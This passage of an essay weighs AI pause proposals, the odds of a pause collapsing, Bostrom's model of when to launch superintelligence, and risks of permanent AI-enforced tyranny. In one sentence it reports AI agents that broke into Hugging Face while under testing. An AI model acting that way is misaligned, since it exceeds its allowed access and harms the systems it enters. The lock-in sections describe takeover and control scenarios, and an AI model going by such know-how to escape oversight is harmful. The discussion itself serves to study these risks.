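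A stricter pause would dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One commenter on Davidson's essay doubted that today's AI was close to an intelligence explosion and thought policy should focus on the chips and the factories. If nobody made new chips, the world's stock would shrink as old ones failed. But a hidden stock would become more valuable as everyone else's ran down, and a country that had secretly kept a factory could pull far ahead. Dismantling the factories would also make it slow and expensive to end the pause on purpose, even after researchers had solved alignment.

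| Proposal | What builds up during the pause | Who gains most by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips, factories, robots and banned algorithms | A government with large data centres that acts first |
| Plan S | Ideas on paper, and any chips that governments keep | A country that has kept its chips and researchers |
| Limits on chips while software improves | More efficient algorithms | A small hidden project with the latest software |
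| No production of advanced chips | Ideas, but hardly any hardware | Anyone who has hidden chips or saved a factory |

### Nobody can unpublish research

Plan A's second principle conflicts with its fourth because governments can't erase knowledge of an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. If the deal collapsed in 2039 and both sides destroyed everything they had built since 2029, they would still have ten years of published research.

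Suppose the deal slowed algorithmic progress to 1.3-fold a year, and that better algorithms speed up an intelligence explosion as much as extra chips do. Ten years of progress would then have the same effect as having 14 times as many chips. If each tenfold increase in chips makes the process five times faster, as estimated, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about 58 days, even if the destruction had gone perfectly.

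Davidson adds that transparency would change the balance of power. China is behind the United States in algorithms today, but under Plan A it could read everything American companies discovered. If the plan collapsed, China would keep that knowledge, and probably the latest chip designs too. Davidson fears that China could then win a race and that a single dictator might end up ruling the world. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase this danger.

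A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion objected more generally to publishing. The reader thought researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which controls on large data centres would not cover. Google's publication of the transformer helped its rivals a great deal. The reader wanted to limit advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make it a serious crime for them to share it.

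Secrecy would have its own dangers. Another commenter replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run it in secret, and the deal would last only if both were too frightened to try. One author thought that restricting what researchers could say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes people who could not discuss their findings widely until they had settled a company's redactions. Once they could, their peers raised many considerations they had missed.

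Transparency may be worth its drawbacks, then, but it can't be undone, and the plan is supposed to be reversible. A compromise would be to publish how companies test their models and what values they train into them, but show the most powerful algorithms only to inspectors. This would allow less outside scrutiny than Kokotajlo wants.

### Who decides when to continue?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A contains "only half of a deal" because it describes at length how governments would monitor each other's computing power and could destroy it, but gives no procedure for making decisions. A reader in the Forethought comments raised a similar worry, asking whether the two countries would settle which research was acceptable by seeing "which president shouts louder".

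The gap matters most when the pause ends. Suppose American scientists conclude in 2038 that it is safe to build superintelligence, and Chinese scientists disagree. If both governments must agree to end the pause, China can prolong it for ever. If either can proceed alone, the pause ends as soon as the less cautious government decides to build. And because each side can destroy the other's data centres, a disagreement about evidence could lead one of them to threaten force.

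Kokotajlo's best answer, which he gave to Rodriguez and Cox, is that the deal would work more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War than like a treaty that leaders sign and then leave alone. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, even without full trust between the two governments. Publishing all research would also let scientists debate each new method openly.

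Both would help with everyday decisions, but they don't settle what happens when the experts remain divided. The wartime allies could all tell when Germany had surrendered, but nobody has an equally clear sign that alignment is solved. So governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence would end the pause, who would judge it, and what happens if the judges disagree. They could revise these rules later, but would at least have them to fall back on.

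### Comparing the way out with the way in

A pause improves the long-run odds only if the world is in less danger when it leaves than it would have been without the pause. A pause can end as planned or collapse, and the danger may be very different in the two cases. Let *N* be the chance of catastrophe with no pause, *P* the chance after a planned exit, *C* the chance after a collapse, and *b* the probability that the pause collapses. The pause reduces the risk if

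(1 − *b*)*P* + *bC* < *N*.

If a planned exit is safer than no pause and a collapse is more dangerous, this means *b* must be less than (*N* − *P*)/(*C* − *P*). The figures below are invented, and *P* is 10% throughout.

| Risk with no pause | Risk after a collapse | The pause helps if its chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 15% | 60% | 10% |

A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 40% chance of doing so within ten years. Such a deal would be good enough in the first two rows but far too fragile in the third. So people who agree about how a pause would work can still disagree about whether to attempt one, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is without it.

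*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) distinguishes two ways to use a long pause. People can prepare for its end, for example by working on alignment, which lowers *P*. Or they can "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely, which lowers *b*. The dispute over dry tinder is mostly about *C*, and some ways of lowering *P* raise *C*. For example, Plan A's large stock of chips would help researchers study alignment, but it would also help anyone who broke the deal.

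If destroying the new data centres returned the world to where it had started, *C* would equal *N*. A pause would then be worth attempting however likely it was to collapse, as long as a planned exit was safer than no pause. Published algorithms and a larger number of capable countries would raise *C* above *N*, while any safety research that survived the collapse would lower it.

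## What does waiting cost?

Pausing is dangerous too. People die every day in the meantime, and a nuclear war or an engineered plague could ruin the future before anyone is ready to build superintelligence.

### State risk and step risk

State risk is the danger that builds up during a wait. Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, is the danger of the launch. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of state risk. Unless people learn to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Waiting doesn't in itself add to the step risk of switching on a superintelligence, and may reduce it if researchers use the time well.

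Suppose the step risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth every year as safety research advances. Other dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, which a successful superintelligence would end. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance after *t* years is

0.999^*t* × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^*t*).

| Years of waiting | Step risk at launch | Chance of success if state risk is 0.1% a year | Chance if state risk is 1% a year |
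|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 95.6% | 79.8% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 96.2% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.0% | 60.4% |
| 100 | Almost none | 90.5% | 36.6% |

To find the best time to stop waiting, let *p* be the step risk now, *d* the amount by which it will fall over the next year, and *h* the state risk for that year. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and launching next year with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *p* + *d*). When *h* is small, waiting is better if

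*d* > *h*(1 − *p*).

So people should keep waiting as long as the yearly fall in step risk is larger than the risk that another year of waiting adds. That added risk is slightly less than *h*, because a disaster during the wait makes no difference in cases where the launch would have failed anyway. In the example, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of step risk and adds 0.08 points. After 29 years the two are equal, and people should launch. If the state risk were 1% a year, they should launch after 8 years.

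The rule accounts for only the next year, so it can end a wait too early if safety research is about to speed up. It also assumes that only superintelligence will ever reduce the state risk.

According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risk in his book to be low compared with the step risk of AI. If natural hazards were the only background danger, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, the best wait in the example would be about 94 years. But the guide also gives an argument from Kenzi Amodei that the state risk may be higher than it looks. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually prevent life from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies in our future, it probably isn't a rogue superintelligence, because a machine that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation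 that did the same. Other dangers would then deserve more concern. But the argument is weak evidence about the next few decades, because the obstacle may be that life hardly ever begins.

### Astronomical waste

Even a perfectly safe wait postpones whatever good would have followed it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much this matters to a total utilitarian, who wants the universe to contain as much well-being as possible and gives equal weight to everyone, whenever they live. He supposed that ten billion people could live around each of the ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Each second of delay in settling those stars would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

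Bostrom argues that this favors safety over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future, while an existential catastrophe could lose all of it. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. For a total utilitarian, then, almost all the expected loss from waiting comes from the state risk, and the stopping rule applies nearly unchanged.

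The opposing essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes Bostrom's argument as the intellectual foundation for treating AI differently from ordinary policy questions such as housing. But the stakes are this large only if the danger eventually ends, as Thorstad's arithmetic showed.

The 2003 essay also noted that the conclusion changes for people who care mainly about those already alive. They want humanity to survive, but they also want today's people to live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first.

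### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom did that calculation twenty-three years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of existing people, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, and leaves future generations to later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is offered a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will kill them before long. He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people can safely decline to play Russian roulette.

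His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

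(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A commenter in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion described a 97% risk as acceptable on this model. Bostrom replied that this description was highly misleading. The calculation leaves out fairness, people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and the option of launching later, which could be far better than launching now or never.

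### How long should people wait?

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The trade-off is the same as in the stopping rule, except that the cost of waiting is now each person's own chance of dying, 1 in 40 or 2.5% a year. If the risk of catastrophe falls continuously at a rate *r*, people live longest on average if the launch comes when that risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

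where *m*₀ is the death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). When the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should come at a risk of about 19%.

Someone facing a 20% risk should therefore wait only eight months. The earlier example, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, gave a wait of 29 years. The waits differ because in Bostrom's model 2.5% of the people who count die each year, while in the earlier example each year brought a 0.1% chance of losing humanity's whole future.

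| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The published table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. A commenter found the mistake by recalculating the results, and Bostrom's formula gives the corrected figure.

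The longest waits come when safety research is fairly slow but still useful, because very fast research soon finishes most of the work, and very slow research brings little improvement while people die waiting.

Bostrom finds that adding further assumptions preserves the general pattern but changes some individual results a great deal. Take a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year. In the basic model, launching now is best. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching now is best again, and if people dislike gambling with their lives as well, the best wait is 4.4 years. The results vary much less when safety research is productive enough to cut the risk by 10% a year, with the same four sets of assumptions giving waits of between 7 and 11 years.

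### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Researchers may learn much more once they have the system itself to study, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. During Phase 1, nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and researchers work with weaker systems (he doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence). Phase 2 begins when developers have built AGI but not yet deployed it. They can then test the real system and use its abilities in safety research. In his account, safety progress in this phase is very fast for a few months, fast for about a year, moderate for several years and very slow after that.

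In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The annual rate of reduction then rises to 70% for about four months and is 25% for the following year, before dropping to 5% and eventually 2%. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. The best pause is 1.3 years if that initial risk is 50%, and five years if it is 95%.

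If people could also speed up Phase 1, they should often do so. Whether the risk today is 20% or 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years of earlier research, build AGI immediately, and then pause for 1.3 years. Those 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by 48%, while the five skipped years would have cut it by only 23%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should approach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

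Hurrying makes the launch more dangerous. From an initial 50%, the risk falls to about 26% at launch if people skip the five years, and to about 20% if they use them and then pause for just as long. In the model, the extra six percentage points of risk are worthwhile because so many people would die during the five years.

The strategy also depends on the finished system doing no harm before its developers deploy it. That is not a safe assumption even for today's AI, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at the time. A commenter compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff edge and pulling the handbrake at the last possible moment. One company could not manage a pause of 1.3 years alone, because the leading company was only about seven weeks ahead in September 2026.

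Safety tests could help developers decide when to launch. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by a further 20%. They do best to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80% of the time. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, and that the option value of a delay depends on the same willingness.

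### How a pause can do harm

A pause that is well timed in a model may still go badly in practice. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or continue in secret. A national security exemption could shift it into the military, where there would be less public oversight. Countries could accuse one another of cheating, and a government that built a powerful system of control to enforce the pause could become more totalitarian.

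A pause, or the campaign for one, could also harm the safety movement. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. If campaigners demand a pause and nothing terrible happens without one, the public may stop listening to them. Extremists could discredit the cause, and companies could respond by uniting against safety researchers. Poor regulation might replace real safety work with paperwork. A pause might also cause a recession, prolong the dangers of existing AI, or leave an overhang that makes later progress more explosive.

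Bostrom also fears that a brief pause could turn into a permanent ban. He compares decision-makers to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Even people with consistent preferences could postpone the launch forever. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait several decades, and by then a new generation with the same preference will have replaced them.

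In the basic model, a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait after a year, because the level of risk at which it is best to launch stays the same while research brings the actual risk closer to it. One commenter thought the model itself might lead to endless postponement by resetting the wait to three years each year, but that would come from people changing their plans.

Bostrom is most comfortable with the leading developer using its lead to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and a tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. He is more open to the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a short, fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres are idle.

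A critic in the discussion objected that many of these harms come from pauses that fail, and that a real pause would last until people agreed it was safe to continue. The objection is partly fair, since Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each harm is. But governments can only adopt a policy that may succeed or fail, so they should consider both possibilities.

### Whose lives count, and who decides?

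In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He objects above all to Bostrom's exclusion of future people, which he finds especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks readers will take away an argument for building superintelligence quickly, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one moral view.

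Bostrom told commenters with similar complaints that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that it helps to study the parts of ethics one at a time, and that his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing one of how the paper presents it. The paper states its restriction clearly and denies that it supports any particular policy, but it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification and ends with a practical slogan.

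Giving future people even a little weight makes the wait much longer. One commenter reran the basic model assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

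Häggström also complains that the paper counts people's welfare but largely ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would be baffled if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Many also want their descendants and humanity to survive. Bostrom does consider care for relatives, but his argument covers only those who are already alive. He argues that this care roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want haste for their grandparents'.

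How much people care about humanity's distant future is partly an empirical question. In the same discussion, one commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead. Bostrom thought that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That seems right, but many people may still care somewhat about the future.

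The surgery comparison also raises the problem of consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making the choice for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent, and finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He also expects the real decision to come from a far from ideal process, and wants to know how people might improve it at the margin.

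Waiting also raises a problem of consent. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier one. A dying person who wanted to take the risk has not agreed to a fifty-year delay. But this is a reason to ask people what they want rather than assume they would take the risk.

Another commenter questioned whether life expectancy is the right measure. Suppose that killing a random 97% of people would let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would approve, yet average life expectancy would be the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble even worse, because the survivors of the killing could at least have children. Bostrom replied that deliberately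 killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that random killing would leave the survivors and the victims very unequal. If such considerations matter, a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch either.

### Would people keep dying at the same rate?

In the basic model, people now alive continue to die at an average rate of 2.5% a year without superintelligence. Better medicine could greatly reduce the number who die in each year of waiting. If the death rate fell by 90%, the eight-month wait would lengthen to nearly 24 years under Bostrom's formula.

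Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people alive now could still expect to live that long. In his fuller model, a large fall in death rates lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically when people discount the future by 3% a year and most of the safety gains come early. He also warns that near-AGI systems could raise death rates, for instance through new biological weapons, which would favour shorter waits.

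Critics complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, although his argument rests on the number of people who die each day. One thought that less autonomous AI could provide many of the benefits without the same danger. Others wanted him to include cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people choose cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow. He said AI might speed up that research, and gave this as another reason to pause late.

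### Moral and empirical disagreements

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. The table shows how long it is best to wait if launching immediately has a 50% risk of catastrophe. One column uses Bostrom's basic model. In the other, everyone who might ever live counts equally, and the assumed state risk is 0.1% a year.

| Yearly cut in the step risk | Only people now alive count | All future people count equally |
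|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

The columns differ almost entirely in their moral assumptions, and the rows in their empirical ones. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best waits under the two moral views would be within five years of each other. If they could cut it by only 1% a year, someone who counts only the living should launch immediately, and someone who counts all future people should wait 170 years. Pessimism about safety research is therefore a reason to launch soon on the first view and to wait a long time on the second, unless the research is making no progress at all.

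## Can a stable state be a bad one?

If the world waits 170 years to build superintelligence, something has to stop people from building it throughout that time. A government strong enough to do this might also be too strong to remove. It could remain stable and keep everyone alive for thousands of years, but under rules that most people hated and couldn't change.

Lock-in is the fixing of values, institutions or a distribution of power for a very long time. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if a very well-informed observer would have given many outcomes a realistic chance before then, but only a few afterwards. Ord's criterion in *The Precipice* is instead that key features have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it is unclear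 whose ability to change them counts. An AI built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so.

They admit that their definition of lock-in doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly imposes a first guess from a thoughtful society that has already considered most of the arguments. Lock-in is therefore not bad by definition, and most people would be glad to see some basic human rights locked in.

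### Why no regime has lasted

Permanent totalitarian rule is the standard example of bad lock-in. Every past tyranny has ended or changed, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a future one might not, because the usual causes of change could disappear once there is AGI. They use "AGI" to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

| What has changed or ended regimes | Example | How AGI could remove the threat |
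|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI officials don't age, and better medicine might keep rulers alive |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | The regime could control the best technology or halt progress |
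| Coups and revolts | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI could replace the soldiers |

The evidence is mixed on how much ageing limits dictatorships. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and an army that can't mutiny would help them more than a longer life.

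### How a regime could preserve its goals

A permanent regime would have to remember its goals, keep following them and defend itself.

Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that modern technology has created. A regime with AGI could store a whole mind and consult it centuries later. That mind could be an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain.

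Digital storage also makes copying errors very rare. Suppose a regime keeps several copies of its founding principles, and each copy of a given character has a 1% chance of being wrong at the next inspection. The inspectors correct each character to match the majority. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 inspections. With five it will be wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven about once in two billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the regime would keep the copies far enough apart that no single bomb or earthquake could destroy them all.

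Storing the original AI perfectly isn't enough, because an AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for each important decision, the regime could start up fresh copies of the original AI, show them the evidence in different orders, and have them discuss the answer. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. If a particular argument kept making the AIs doubt the regime's principles, the regime could stop them from hearing it. Even an incoherent ideology might survive if the regime prevented all progress in philosophy.

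The regime could defend itself by having a loyal AI watch every person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold each decade. At that rate, each watcher would cost about $400 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

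### What could still break it

They argue that lock-in would be feasible, but it may still be unlikely if hardly anyone wants to create an institution they couldn't later change. The argument also depends on people being able to align AI, though a regime without competitors would face an easier version of that problem. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive ways of checking them.

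Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could stop all economic and technological progress. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens as powerful as itself. They still give at least a 20% chance that a society could remain stable for trillions of years. They can't rule out every source of drift in an AI's goals, and they are unsure whether a highly centralised world would be more vulnerable to hacking.

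They also grant that careful moral thought might lead everyone to similar conclusions. In that case a regime could keep different values only by refusing to think about them.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of that argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody has watched an AI learn continuously for even a decade to see whether its goals stay the same. But a tyranny that lasted a thousand years rather than a million could still be a disaster. It would need far less reliable machinery to last that long, and it could do irreversible harm in that time.

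### How safety measures could lead to tyranny

A permanent tyranny can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose that governments become frightened of engineered plagues and agree to worldwide surveillance, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis suggests they might have to. They create an agency that can enter any laboratory, and they use AI to analyse the recordings because there are too many for people to watch. The agency prevents any release of a plague for twenty years.

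The agency's directors now have most of what a permanent regime would need. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that putting such measures in place takes a lot of resources, but that once a society has done so, making its institutions last much longer might take few more. The directors could secure their position for a few decades, then for a few centuries, without having to plan for eternity, and there might be no single moment when lock-in happened and people knew they had to resist.

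The danger that justified the agency would also help protect it, because its directors could accuse anyone who wanted to dismantle it of exposing the world to plagues. They might be right.

If such a system had a 0.1% chance each year of being taken over by rulers who could make their rule permanent, the risk would be about 2% over 20 years, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A safety measure that is well worth adopting in an emergency can therefore be terrible to keep permanently.

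William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power. If many groups could build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible bioweapon, it may seem safer to have only one or a few powerful groups. MacAskill called this "not an insane view", but he thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, even after reflecting on them. People who fight their way to absolute power are also not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show, and once they have it, hardly anyone dares to tell them they are wrong.

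Power can concentrate without a coup. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* notes that if AI replaces workers, wealth may shift to the owners of capital, who are a much smaller group. Fewer value systems would then influence the future.

### Safe, but undecided

Several philosophers have tried to describe a world that is secure against disaster but whose people have not yet decided what to aim for. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom recommends aiming for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state. A sustainable state is one that people could stay in for a long time. A sustainable trajectory is a course of development with a high chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, even if no stage of it could last. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket that can't hover forever and so needs a trajectory that escapes the Earth's gravity. By this standard,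 a totalitarian world is a failure however safe it is, because it doesn't lead to anything better.

The long reflection, the second of Ord's three stages, would be one part of such a trajectory. Ord suggests that people might spend centuries or more working out what is valuable, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that should wait. Ord's examples include genetic changes to human biology. He compares the whole process, becoming safe and then reflecting, to designing a constitution for humanity.

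MacAskill proposed a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). A viatopia, from the Latin for "by way of", is a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go next. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. Another might be Robert Nozick's world of many communities, where each pursues its own ideal, nobody can impose theirs on the others, and everyone is free to leave.

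MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians decide what a perfect society would look like and aim for it. Their plans have usually looked appalling to later generations, and ours probably would too. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which he called "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly has a similar idea called "protopia". MacAskill thinks this second approach is often sensible, but that it won't help people choose what to do when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. They might have to decide, for example, whether to hurry towards cures for disease or slow down to become wiser and safer.

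His list of what a viatopia might need begins with things that would be useful to a society whatever its aims. They are wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He then adds conditions that would help a society steer:

- Many different futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments tend to win over time.
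- Decision-making helps people achieve what they value as fully as possible.
- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. The version with footnotes, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

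The definition on its own allows a viatopia to be quite dangerous, and the requirement of safety comes from the list. If extinction is worth nothing, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, while one certain to reach a future worth 40% of the best would not. For people who don't think values can be measured this way, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

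### Who decides when it ends?

The first and last conditions for steering are in tension. If people can change anything, they can vote in a dictator who will never leave, but strict limits on what they can change may leave them stuck with the founders' mistakes.

A partial answer is to lock in a procedure but leave its results open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a stable institution that can change only through a few approved means, such as voting or moral reflection. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of the American Constitutional Convention. The delegates locked in a system that allowed debate, experiment and amendment, although they could have given one family absolute power.

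But a procedure still needs a rule for how much agreement is enough. Suppose ten blocs of countries vote on an irreversible plan, such as settling distant stars under a particular set of laws. Each bloc has an 80% chance of approving the plan if it is good and a 40% chance if it is bad, and they vote independently.

| Votes needed | Chance that a good plan passes | Chance that a bad plan passes |
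|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 97% | 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 1.2% |
| All 10 | 11% | 0.01% |

Supporters of a rejected plan can try again, and an irreversible plan has to pass only once, so requiring eight votes is a weaker compromise than it looks. If a bad plan came up every year and the blocs decided afresh each time, it would have an even chance of passing within about 56 years. Requiring a plan to pass two ballots a generation apart would help, since a bad plan would pass both only about once in 6,600 attempts. A good plan would pass both 46% of the time, and its supporters could try again if it failed.

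Real blocs don't decide from scratch, and requiring unanimity would give each of them a veto. It also matters who gets a vote. MacAskill asks whether AIs and future generations should have a say, but hasn't settled on answers. If each AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies might win.

### Hanson's criticism of the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea is a mistake. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021), he argues that irreversible change can come from many small choices as well as from a few momentous decisions. Because people influence one another, their small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. For example, Ord would like humanity to pause before altering its own biology, but if each couple made a modest choice about their child's genes, humanity could be very different in three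 generations without anyone having decided that it should be.

Preventing that kind of change for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord hopes that existential security needs only the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson replies that a long reflection would need something that deserves to be called a world government. He adds that people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could always block it. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years "would ever want to stop".

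EA Forum's *Long reflection* also concludes from these criticisms that it may be a mistake to assume safety always comes first, because becoming safe may already settle much of what people meant to decide during the reflection.

Defenders can reply that they want to postpone only the largest decisions. *For A Deep Reflection* describes the central idea as modest and even a bit trivial. AI has improved enormously since 2023, so decision-making could be much better after another decade or more of progress, and a choice that will matter for billions of years is worth that wait. This is a good reason to delay a deliberate launch of starships, but it is a weaker answer to Hanson's point about gradual change, because gradual change happens without a decision that anyone could postpone.

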